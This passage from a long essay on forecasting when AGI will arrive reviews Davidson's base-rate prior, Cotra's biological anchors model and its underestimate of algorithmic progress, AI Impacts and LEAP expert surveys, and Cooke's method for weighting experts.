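In October 2024, Brundage announced a change of mind in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, for a different reason. Most policymakers won't act unless they see the situation as urgent, so if it is urgent, somebody has to explain why in a way they find credible. Brundage still described many policy actions as fairly independent of the exact timeline, but now listed the assessment and forecasting of AI progress first among research interests. Brundage also saw a huge opportunity for nonprofits in this area, partly because people often dismiss industry's claims about rapid progress as hype.

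The two positions are more compatible than they first appear, because they concern different people's choices. Someone already working on AI regulation may do the same work whether AGI is due in 2030 or 2040. But a convincing forecast might prompt a legislator who is doing nothing to act, and it would be worth a lot if it did. The view that people had mostly been persuaded already did not hold up.

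Persuading policymakers also takes different research from narrowing down when AGI will arrive. Brundage wanted researchers to measure what AI can do, extrapolate from those measurements, and combine the results with analysis of what particular policies would achieve. Brundage also recognised that forecasting could become very rigorous while governments stayed slow, and wanted to study why issues such as Covid do or don't come to seem urgent.

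### Plans that change with every forecast

In April 2025, Elmore (2025) made a stronger version of the argument in *Enough about AI timelines*, writing that people had known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe was too high and too close. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced AI. Elmore argued that a plan that changes with every new forecast is too fragile and should be replaced with a sturdier one. Elmore made an exception for careful forecasts, such as the scenario *AI 2027*, that inform a person's own work or help with outreach.

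Elmore had seen people give up projects whose benefits would peak around 2029, then spend months looking for faster projects that turned out worse. Their mistake was to treat the median of a forecast as a deadline. Suppose a project will do 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of good in its first four years, while a faster one would take six months to find and then do 2.5 units a year. Someone who treats a median two years away as a deadline switches, because they count 3 units for the first project and 3.75 for the second. But say the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived is 75% after one year, 50% after two, 40% after three and 30% after four. If each year's work counts only when AGI hasn't arrived by the end of that year, the original project does an expected 4.15 units of good over the four years and the faster one 3.94. The numbers are invented, but they show how someone can make a worse choice in response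 to a good forecast.

Elmore's advice goes too far as a general rule, though. The funder with three plans did better by switching after the 70% study than by always following the robust plan. The dangers are reacting to forecasts that contain little information and forgetting that switching has drawbacks.

The case for pushing for a pause now may also depend on timelines more than Elmore allows. The commenter calebp asked how soon to expect warning shots, meaning incidents serious enough to alarm the public, and how quickly a campaign should use its money and people. David Kristoffersson cited Shulman's argument that pushing too early could spoil the chance of getting a pause when it matters most. Elmore replied that spreading the idea early would make people more likely to turn to it after a warning shot, and that PauseAI would gain influence by campaigning rather than use it up. Cook's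 model assumes that influence fades within a few years. Research on how political influence grows and fades might therefore help settle this dispute more than research on when AGI will arrive.

Most people who replied to Elmore agreed that small changes in timelines get too much attention. Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety, thought it mattered whether AGI was 2, 5 or 20 years away, or much further, but that finer distinctions often didn't. David Manheim said society would need the same policies for 90% unemployment whether it was 5 or 7 years away. Benjamin Todd, who later scored forecasts of AI progress, thought many effective altruists should reassess their plans after the large shift between 2022 and 2024, but not every month. He added that some people can have about ten times as much influence if they first build up skills or an organisation. Ignoring any good they do in the meantime,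 this is worth it if they have more than a 10% chance of still having time to use that influence, so only very short timelines should stop them.

The choices that commenters did tie to a date have widely spaced thresholds:

| Choice | Dates that would change it | Whose view |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the best current safety idea, or look for better ones | Before or after about 18 months | johnswentworth |
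| Recruit experienced researchers, or train beginners | Before or after about 5 years | johnswentworth |
| Scale up existing methods, seek new ones, or build the field | 5, 10 or 20 years | Safety researcher replying to Brundage |
| Specialise in influencing Republicans, or consider Democrats | Before or after January 2029 | OscarD, replying to Elmore |

A fairly small difference in timelines can matter when it falls across a fixed date, as in the political example. A Republican administration governs the United States until January 2029, and OscarD gave the Democrats about a 50% chance of holding the presidency after that. Interpolating between the quartiles of the current Metaculus forecast gives roughly a one-in-three chance of AGI before January 2029. A study that raised this to two in three could reasonably change which party a lobbyist gets to know. Timelines can also affect the choice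 of country. In Forethought's long-timelines scenario, AI research is fully automated by the end of 2045, and China and the United States are about equally likely to be in the lead.

The commenter tlevin made the fullest case against Elmore, arguing that narrower estimates would help people decide which administration to plan for, when to spend philanthropic money, whether to go to graduate school, and how much to invest in safety methods designed for today's models. According to tlevin, most of the people who might take the most important actions didn't yet believe that very powerful AI could arrive within the decade, and evidence-based forecasts had already drawn attention to the risks, including in governments.

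Elmore thought elites would be more receptive once the public was worried. She also thought timelines are a poor way to convince either group, because they cause panic and invite people to quibble with the numbers. tlevin replied that specific forecasts can also help people who see disaster as vaguely inevitable, and that some models give later dates than those people mention at AI companies and Bay Area parties. Neither named a government decision that a forecast had changed.

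## A cheap base rate and an expensive model of the same date

In 2020 and 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, released two staff estimates of when very powerful AI would arrive. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used a base rate, meaning how often an outcome has occurred in comparable cases. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, modelled how much computing power such an AI would need and when somebody could afford it. Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of arrival by the end of 2036, and Cotra's was about 15%.

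Davidson and Cotra forecast slightly different things. Davidson's AGI can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. Cotra's "transformative AI" (TAI) is software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, at 20 to 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

The effort differed too. Anyone can do Davidson's basic calculation in a minute, while Cotra worked on the biological anchors report mainly from May 2019 to July 2020. But Davidson's full report was also a large project, and three academics reviewed it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) recalled that Open Philanthropy's investigations of this kind generally took more than a year.

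### Counting years as failed attempts

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Davidson began by applying Laplace's answer to AGI. The calculation assumes that each year of AI research has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and that at the start every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $m$ years without AGI, the chance of it arriving the next year is $1/(m+2)$. The field began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 such years. That gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance over the 16 years to 2036.

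The trouble is that Laplace's rule also gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Ambitious research projects almost never go that fast. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability, $f$. After $m$ failures, next year's chance is $1/(1/f+m)$. To find the chance of success within $n$ years, multiply together the chances of failing in each year, which mostly cancel, and subtract the result from 1:

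$$P=1-\prod_{k=0}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{1/f+m+k}\right)=\frac{n}{1/f+m+n-1}$$

With $m=64$ and $n=16$, the formula gives the last column below. The other columns follow from the same assumptions.

| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 failures in a row | 16-year chance at the start | 16-year chance after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 14% | 8.9% |
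| 1/300 | 82% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The 64 failures are strong evidence against Laplace's value but weak evidence about the others. Someone who thought in 1956 that 1/100 and 1/1000 were equally likely should have shifted only to 39% for 1/100 and 61% for 1/1000 by 2020. Yet the two values give forecasts that differ by a factor of six, so the forecast depends mainly on a number that the history of AI barely constrains.

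The failures are also weak evidence that AGI is far away. At $f=1/300$, they lower the 16-year chance only from 5.1% to 4.2%. To get about 0.5%, a sceptic would need $f=1/3000$, which means believing in 1956 that AGI had only an even chance of arriving within 3,000 years. The weakness of this evidence is probably the most useful result in Davidson's report, because people commonly dismiss AGI on the grounds that decades of attempts have failed.

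The formula also sets how strongly the forecaster's initial belief resists change. Davidson measures this in "virtual successes", imaginary past successes that the forecaster counts alongside the real failures. The formula uses one virtual success. Using half of one gives the failures more weight and lowers the central estimate from 4.2% to 3.6%.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

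Davidson chose $f$ by comparing AGI with four reference classes.

| Reference class | Implied first-trial probability | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
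| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Mathematical conjectures have the best data of any class but resemble AGI least. For the most relevant class, Davidson listed 11 achievements with a median completion time of 75 years, but a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed. The estimate of 1/300 is meant to allow for those failures. Davidson preferred a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value, but described all the arguments as fairly weak.

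A calendar year may also be the wrong unit for a trial, because AI research has grown quickly and a recent year contains more attempts than an early one. Davidson instead counted each 1% increase in the total research done so far as a trial. He set the new first-trial probability so that the estimate would stay the same for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research. Such a field has about four trials a year, while AI research, growing at about 11%, has more than ten, which raises the central estimate from 4% to 8%.

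Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The overall figure of 8% comes from giving each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and keeping 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Davidson's low and high estimates were 1% and 18%. The computing estimate uses forecasts of prices and spending, which Davidson took largely from a draft of Cotra's report. So by the time the base rate reached 15%, it was no longer very easy to produce, or independent of the larger model.

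### Objections to the reference class

A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's forum summary, pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and treatments that extend life faster than people age. If the method gives each of these a decent chance, it may predict far more revolutions than actually happen. Davidson had included the third reference class to guard against this, but put little trust in the exact cap it produced. A better check, which Davidson suggested as future research, would be to list what people in 1920 expected to be the big technologies of the century, apply the method to them and count how many arrived. This would test the method against known outcomes, which a longer argument about AGI can't do.

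Another reader of the forum summary thought the estimate was too low because people who ask about AI timelines are concentrated in the period just before AGI arrives. If their number grows exponentially until then, half of them will live during the last doubling. But anyone who made the same argument during an earlier surge of interest in AI would have been wrong.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, called the prior useless, doubting that AGI research has a clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson's report partly answers this. Laplace's rule depends on arbitrary units, since it gives 83% for the first decade if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month. A forecaster can avoid this problem by first deciding how likely success is over, say, 20 years and then calculating $f$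 for any unit they like. But this doesn't help them choose between counting years, researchers and computing power, and that choice moves the central estimate from 4% to 15%.

The starting date matters less. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate work since 5000 BC. When Davidson weighted the years since then by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 was worth only 139 to 220 modern years, and the central estimate fell only to about 3%. Counting every year equally would cut the estimate to about 0.2%, but technology advanced very slowly for most of that time.

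The method's most serious weakness, which Davidson acknowledged, is that it ignores what AI can actually do. With $f=1/300$ and calendar years as trials, it gives a 1 in 364 chance of AGI in the year after the end of 2020, and a 1 in 370 chance in the year after the end of 2026 if AGI hasn't arrived by then, regardless of what AI systems learned to do in those six years.

### Pricing a training run

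Cotra's model treats computing power as the main bottleneck, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains. (Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI.) Training becomes affordable in the first year, $Y$, when

$$S(Y)\times H(Y)\ge\frac{R}{A(Y)}$$

Here $S$ is what the biggest spender will pay for one training run, $H$ is how much computation a dollar buys, $R$ is the computation needed with 2020 methods, and $A$ is how much more efficient training methods have become since 2020. Cotra was very unsure of $R$, so she gave it a wide probability distribution. The chance that training is affordable by a given year is the share of that distribution covering values of $R$ that the biggest spender could pay for by then.

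The biological anchors are guesses at $R$. The lowest is the roughly $10^{24}$ operations that a human brain performs between birth and the age of 30, according to figures in Davidson's report. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had already taken about a third of that. The highest is the roughly $10^{41}$ operations performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. The anchors in between are estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. This training needs more computation if each piece of training experience is a long task. Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors.

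Epoch AI's table of forecasts lists a median of 2052 for Cotra's model, with a 10% chance by 2031, and a median after 2100 for Davidson's. When Epoch AI averaged several models, it gave Cotra's a weight of 0.50 and Davidson's 0.28.

In *Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin*, Lin questioned whether the AI designs of 2022 would scale to AGI at all. Lin also doubted that evolution provides a safe upper limit, because nobody knows how to define a set of designs that contains a suitable one and is small enough to search. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought the model's premises were plainly false and that, if anything, its timelines were too long. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the model useful for setting bounds on timelines, as he explained in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about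 bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. It only partly succeeded as a bound, since it gave less than a 10% chance to AGI by 2030, a date that many forecasters now take seriously.

### The revisions and the error

Cotra's own median moved from about 2050 to about 2040 within two years, and the chance of arrival by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) lists the reasons roughly in order of importance. The first is that Cotra had pictured an AI that could do almost everything remote workers do, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon do the rest. New evidence came further down the list, including the continued success of larger models and surprisingly fast progress on some benchmarks. So a large part of the ten-year shift came from reconsidering what the AI would need to do,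 which didn't require better estimates of the brain.

Cotra also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as the model had assumed. The larger error was in the growth rates, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares with later measurements by Epoch AI. Cotra was close on the growth of spending and the falling price of computation, but she expected training methods to become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. With smaller errors in the same direction, this meant effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

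An error in the growth rate compounds each year, unlike an error in the starting point. Suppose AGI needs ten billion times the effective computing power of 2020. Reaching that takes 18 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and just under ten at 10.7-fold. Underestimating the starting point tenfold adds less than two years at the slower rate. Replacing only the 30% with 200% would raise annual growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold, so this one input explains most of the gap.

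Cotra's figure came mainly from one paper on image recognition, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, so efficiency rose by about 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimize for a system that nobody has built. Even 68% a year was far too low, and Cotra's caution made the error worse. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found the simple improvements. Hernandez and Brown had themselves reported faster gains for some newer kinds of AI.

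Cotra wrote at the time that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Much of the criticism concerned the anchors, which mattered less. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the result. A few more weeks on algorithmic progress would probably have improved the forecast more than any amount of work on the evolution anchor.

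### What the extra work bought

The extra work changed the estimate for 2036 only modestly. The one-minute calculation gives 4%, Davidson's full report gives 8%, and Cotra's gives 15%, which is within Davidson's range of 1% to 18%. The hypothetical $1 billion project required a chance above 25% by 2036, so a funder would have rejected it on all three estimates. The two reports differ much more on the chance by 2100. Davidson gives 20% for AGI, while Cotra's model gives 78% for transformative AI.

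I think the more valuable product was a list of quantities that other people could check, which they can't do for the value of 1/300 given to $f$. By 2022 a reader of Cotra's update was asking whether efficiency was doubling every year instead of every two and a half years. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared the model's inputs with forecasts from a tournament. In the debate under Yudkowsky's post, a commenter noted that Cotra had expected billion-dollar training runs by 2025, while superforecasters asked in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. People could settle that disagreement within a few years.

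Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model estimated that AGI would arrive in 2043. Using Epoch AI's measurements as inputs moved the estimate to 2030. Astral Codex Ten presents this as encouraging, because correcting a couple of inputs was enough to bring the forecast in line with current opinion. That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, since current opinion may also be wrong.

A forecaster can also hide a guess in a model with so many adjustable inputs. One reader recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to a value that seemed more plausible, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, the forecaster might as well admit that the intuition came first. The reader answered that using the model had changed the intuition. The critic is right that the model didn't determine the date. But two people whose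 dates differ by 20 years can use the model to trace their disagreement to, for example, the efficiency of training, which researchers can measure. The AI Futures Project's model has the same advantage.

Cotra's more recent changes have come from watching AI systems. In January 2026 she predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released in February reached about 12 hours. In a later post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and said this was much more likely within three to five years. According to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, a summary of an interview from the same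 month, she expects AI that beats the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s.

It is harder to show that either report changed a decision. Yudkowsky believes that mistaken long timelines determined how Open Philanthropy and its allies spent their money. A commenter replied that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding was aimed at scenarios with timelines shorter than 30 years, partly because many staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. Cotra's account of the 2022 revision suggests that the date had little effect on spending. A ten-year shift should in theory have moved money from other risks to AI, but Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI and lacked people to find and assess grants. Cotra expected the main effect to be that she would be more forceful and less sheepish about urgency when recruiting people to work on AI safety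 or policy.

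## What more experts and more surveys add

Davidson's and Cotra's forecasts each relied heavily on one person's judgment, and Cotra moved her date by ten years when she reconsidered. The alternative, expert elicitation, is to collect probabilities from many specialists by a fixed procedure, in the hope that their individual mistakes cancel out. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute has questioned its LEAP panel about once a month since June 2025.

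### Surveying thousands of researchers

AI Impacts sent its 2016 survey to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 of the 1,634 researchers replied. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers at six conferences and journals, and 15% took part. It paid about 2,000 of them $50 each, or roughly $100,000 in total, for about 15 minutes' work, according to Grace (2025) in *FAQ*.

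Grace, who leads the surveys, took care to avoid a biased sample. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI had no special reason to accept. The team also looked up details of people who hadn't replied and found that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to answer. Researchers with that background tended to expect advanced AI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

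The survey asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these dates for a 50% chance:

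| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecasts in the last two columns differ by more than sixty years in every survey, though they should be close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

Nobody knows why the questions about tasks and occupations get different answers. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues also suggested that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task", or may have answered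 about adoption despite the instructions. AI Impacts could test these explanations by changing one feature of the question at a time for random groups of respondents. That would probably teach forecasters more than another few thousand answers to the existing questions.

The format of the question also mattered. Half the respondents gave a probability for each of several fixed years, and the other half gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities. For all tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their field had covered since they joined it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years.

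Combining the answers involves further choices. AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, merged the two questions in the 2023 data, took the median respondent, and got 2073, but had very little confidence that the median was better than the average. Averaging the dates would not work, because a few people give enormous numbers. Among those who named a year for a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks, the median answer was 20 years away and the mean was 1,310.

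These differences are large enough to matter to a funder. The hypothetical $1 billion project was worth funding only if AGI had more than a 25% chance of arriving within ten years. In Adamczewski's tables, researchers asked for the chance within ten years gave a median of 10% for all tasks and 0% for all occupations. Researchers asked instead how many years it would take to reach a given chance of all tasks gave medians of 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance, which implies about 23% within ten years. A funder using any of these three figures would have turned the project down, though 23% is just below the threshold.

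### What repeating the survey showed

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release. Dates for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. These changes were smaller partly because researchers already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, which left less room for the dates to move.

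The 2023 survey was also a good test of whether a bigger sample helps, because it had nearly four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey, and those from the four new venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two. The margin of error around the average roughly halved. Grace and colleagues warn readers not to mistake this for growing agreement, since the individual forecasts were as scattered as before. In Adamczewski's analysis, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities ranging from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

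Survey forecasts that can move thirteen years in little over a year go out of date quickly. AI Impacts ran another edition in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that results were coming soon. In May 2026 that post was still the newest on the AI Impacts blog. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues therefore had to use the 2023 figures as the latest from a large survey in their 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They argue that even yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s.

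Grace thinks the surveys are useful mainly because they disproved what people used to say, that nobody who worked in AI was worried about it. She doesn't treat them as reliable forecasts. The median respondent has always given at least a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, and the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed scientific paper of 2017. Brundage described this use of timeline research to persuade people, and one survey can provide most of that benefit.

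### A smaller panel that answers every month

LEAP has fewer experts but asks each of them to do more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts in the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each wave has five or six questions, and panelists explain their answers in writing. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90.

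Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 a survey. If everyone completed all twelve surveys in a year, these payments would total about $870,000, not counting accuracy prizes or staff. That is almost nine times what AI Impacts paid its respondents in 2023.

Much of the extra money pays for better questions and for surveying the same people repeatedly. Most LEAP questions have detailed rules for deciding the answer, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Surveying the same people lets the institute check whether a change in the average came from people changing their minds or from different people replying. In the spring of 2026, for example, it repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. Among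 experts who answered both times, the average rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, despite nine months of rapid progress.

A well-chosen panel can still be unrepresentative if some groups respond more than others. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered, while employees of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited and only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this and found that the main results hardly changed. But reweighting assumes that the lab employees who answered think like those who didn't. If the employees who expect AGI soonest are too busy to fill in surveys, the reweighted results will still underrepresent their views.

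Another group of forecasters gave much earlier dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, and their median forecasts for several 2025 benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Asking a different group moved the date by almost two decades, far more than quadrupling the AI Impacts sample did.

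### Uncertainty that more respondents can't remove

On many questions, LEAP experts give a range as well as a best guess. Murphy and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers and pool the distributions. If expert $i$ has a mean forecast $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the variance of the pooled distribution splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X)=\operatorname{E}\!\left[\sigma_i^2\right]+\operatorname{Var}(\mu_i)$$

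The first term is the average expert's own uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement between experts. Across all the questions that allowed a range, uncertainty made up 49% of the variance and disagreement 51%.

More respondents reduce sampling error, which comes from asking some experts rather than all of them. They don't reduce either term in the equation, the experts' own uncertainty or their disagreement. One LEAP question was about the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The median forecast was 18%, and the pooled distribution had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, with 47% of the variance due to disagreement. With 339 experts, the sampling error of the average forecast is about 0.8 points. Four times as many experts would cut it to 0.4 but would not change the standard deviation of 22 points. The experts' own uncertainty will shrink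 only if somebody finds new evidence, and their disagreement will shrink only if some experts persuade others or events prove some of them wrong.

A large crowd can still be more accurate than its members, because errors in opposite directions cancel. But errors that everyone shares don't. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ experts has an error of

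$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Suppose a typical expert is off by 10 years and the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5 (both numbers are invented). Averaging ten experts' forecasts reduces the error to 7.4 years, and averaging 339 or 2,778 reduces it only to 7.1.

The real correlation is unknown, but AI experts seem to make the same mistakes. In late 2025, LEAP asked how well AI would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, while earlier models had solved three between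 them. The jump was therefore less dramatic than it looks, but the model still reached 33% years earlier than the median expert expected.

Adding more kinds of expert may not help much either. Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists. This could mean that all four groups have weighed the evidence well, or that they all rely on the same sources.

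### The spring 2026 forecasts

LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, defined AGI as AI that performs at the level of a 90th-percentile professional in non-physical work. It asked how likely most panelists were to agree before 2100 that AI had reached that level. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary instead defines AGI as AI that beats the best humans at the vast majority of such work. That is a higher standard, so someone who relied on the footnote would think the forecast was about more capable AI than it was.

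| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% | not reported |
| Year of AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | not reported |
| Year AI does 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task with 80% success by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

It's easy to misread the 2050 figure as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It applies only if AGI arrives this century. Someone who gives that 80%, and then gives 50% to arrival by 2050, has an overall credence of 40% in AGI by 2050. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so their overall chance passes 50% in about 2057. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from separate answers.)

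That is ten years later than the AI Impacts date for all tasks, even though the LEAP survey came two and a half years later and left out physical work, which should have made its milestone easier to reach. The wording may explain some of the difference, since AI Impacts asked what would be feasible and LEAP asked about a product on the market that most of a panel would recognise as AGI. The respondents were also different. Given these differences, comparing the two medians gives very little evidence about whether experts now expect AGI sooner.

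The panel's answers about software tasks make its thinking clearer. When the survey opened, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success took people 1.5 hours. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implied a doubling every seven months, which matches the long-run average. But they didn't expect 8-hour tasks until 2030, which implies a doubling only every 29 to 39 months after 2026. So the median forecasts fit a trend that continues for eight months and then slows to about a quarter of its speed.

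Three days before the survey closed, METR reported a 3.1-hour result, which already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly matched the other two forecasts. One result can't show whether the later slowdown will happen. But experts who expected it should say what will cause it, and their written explanations may be a better guide to the slowdown than the median forecast.

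### When a forecast of votes became a probability

The first version of the LEAP white paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario that matched some claims by AI company leaders. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the difference, and titotal explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

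Take someone who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. They expect 85% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% to do so if it doesn't. Their average forecast of the vote is

$$0.23\times 85\%+0.77\times 20\%\approx 35\%$$

The institute scores these answers by squared error, which rewards giving the average, so this person should answer 35%. If everyone had reasoned this way and had the same expectations about the vote, an answer of 23% would have meant a credence of only about 5% in rapid progress.

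Probably few people did. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted misreading it. So the 23% mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can now separate them. Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers by 2030, while the Metaculus forecast for reliable general household robots was 2032. Someone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the closest match, but the description may have led people to expect more progress.

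The institute corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of its authors, defended asking about votes because the institute can count them in 2030 and reward accurate forecasts, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. He said that the paper's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that a flaw in one question out of 18 didn't undermine the rest, but thought this was the question most readers cared about. The suggested fix, which would add a question or two to the survey, was to ask people directly how likely rapid progress is and to ask separately how the panel will vote.

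The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the worst of this because it asks for a probability, but it is the probability of a vote rather than of AGI itself. A panelist who is sure that AGI will come but doubts that colleagues will acknowledge it should answer less than 100%.

### Weighting experts by test questions

All these figures give the experts roughly equal weight. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke described a method for giving more weight to experts who judge more accurately how much they know. Analysts have used it for subjects such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions, where data are scarce and experts disagree.

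Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the quantities that the study is about, and also for a set of test questions, often ten or more, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. If an expert's ranges are right, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above that. Call these expected shares $p_j$ and the shares that actually occur $s_j$. With $N$ test questions, the expert's calibration score is

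$$C=1-F\!\left(2N\sum_{j=1}^{4}s_j\ln\frac{s_j}{p_j}\right)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that an expert whose ranges were right would do at least this badly through bad luck. Cooke multiplies it by a second score, which rewards narrow ranges, to get the expert's weight. An expert whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets no weight at all.

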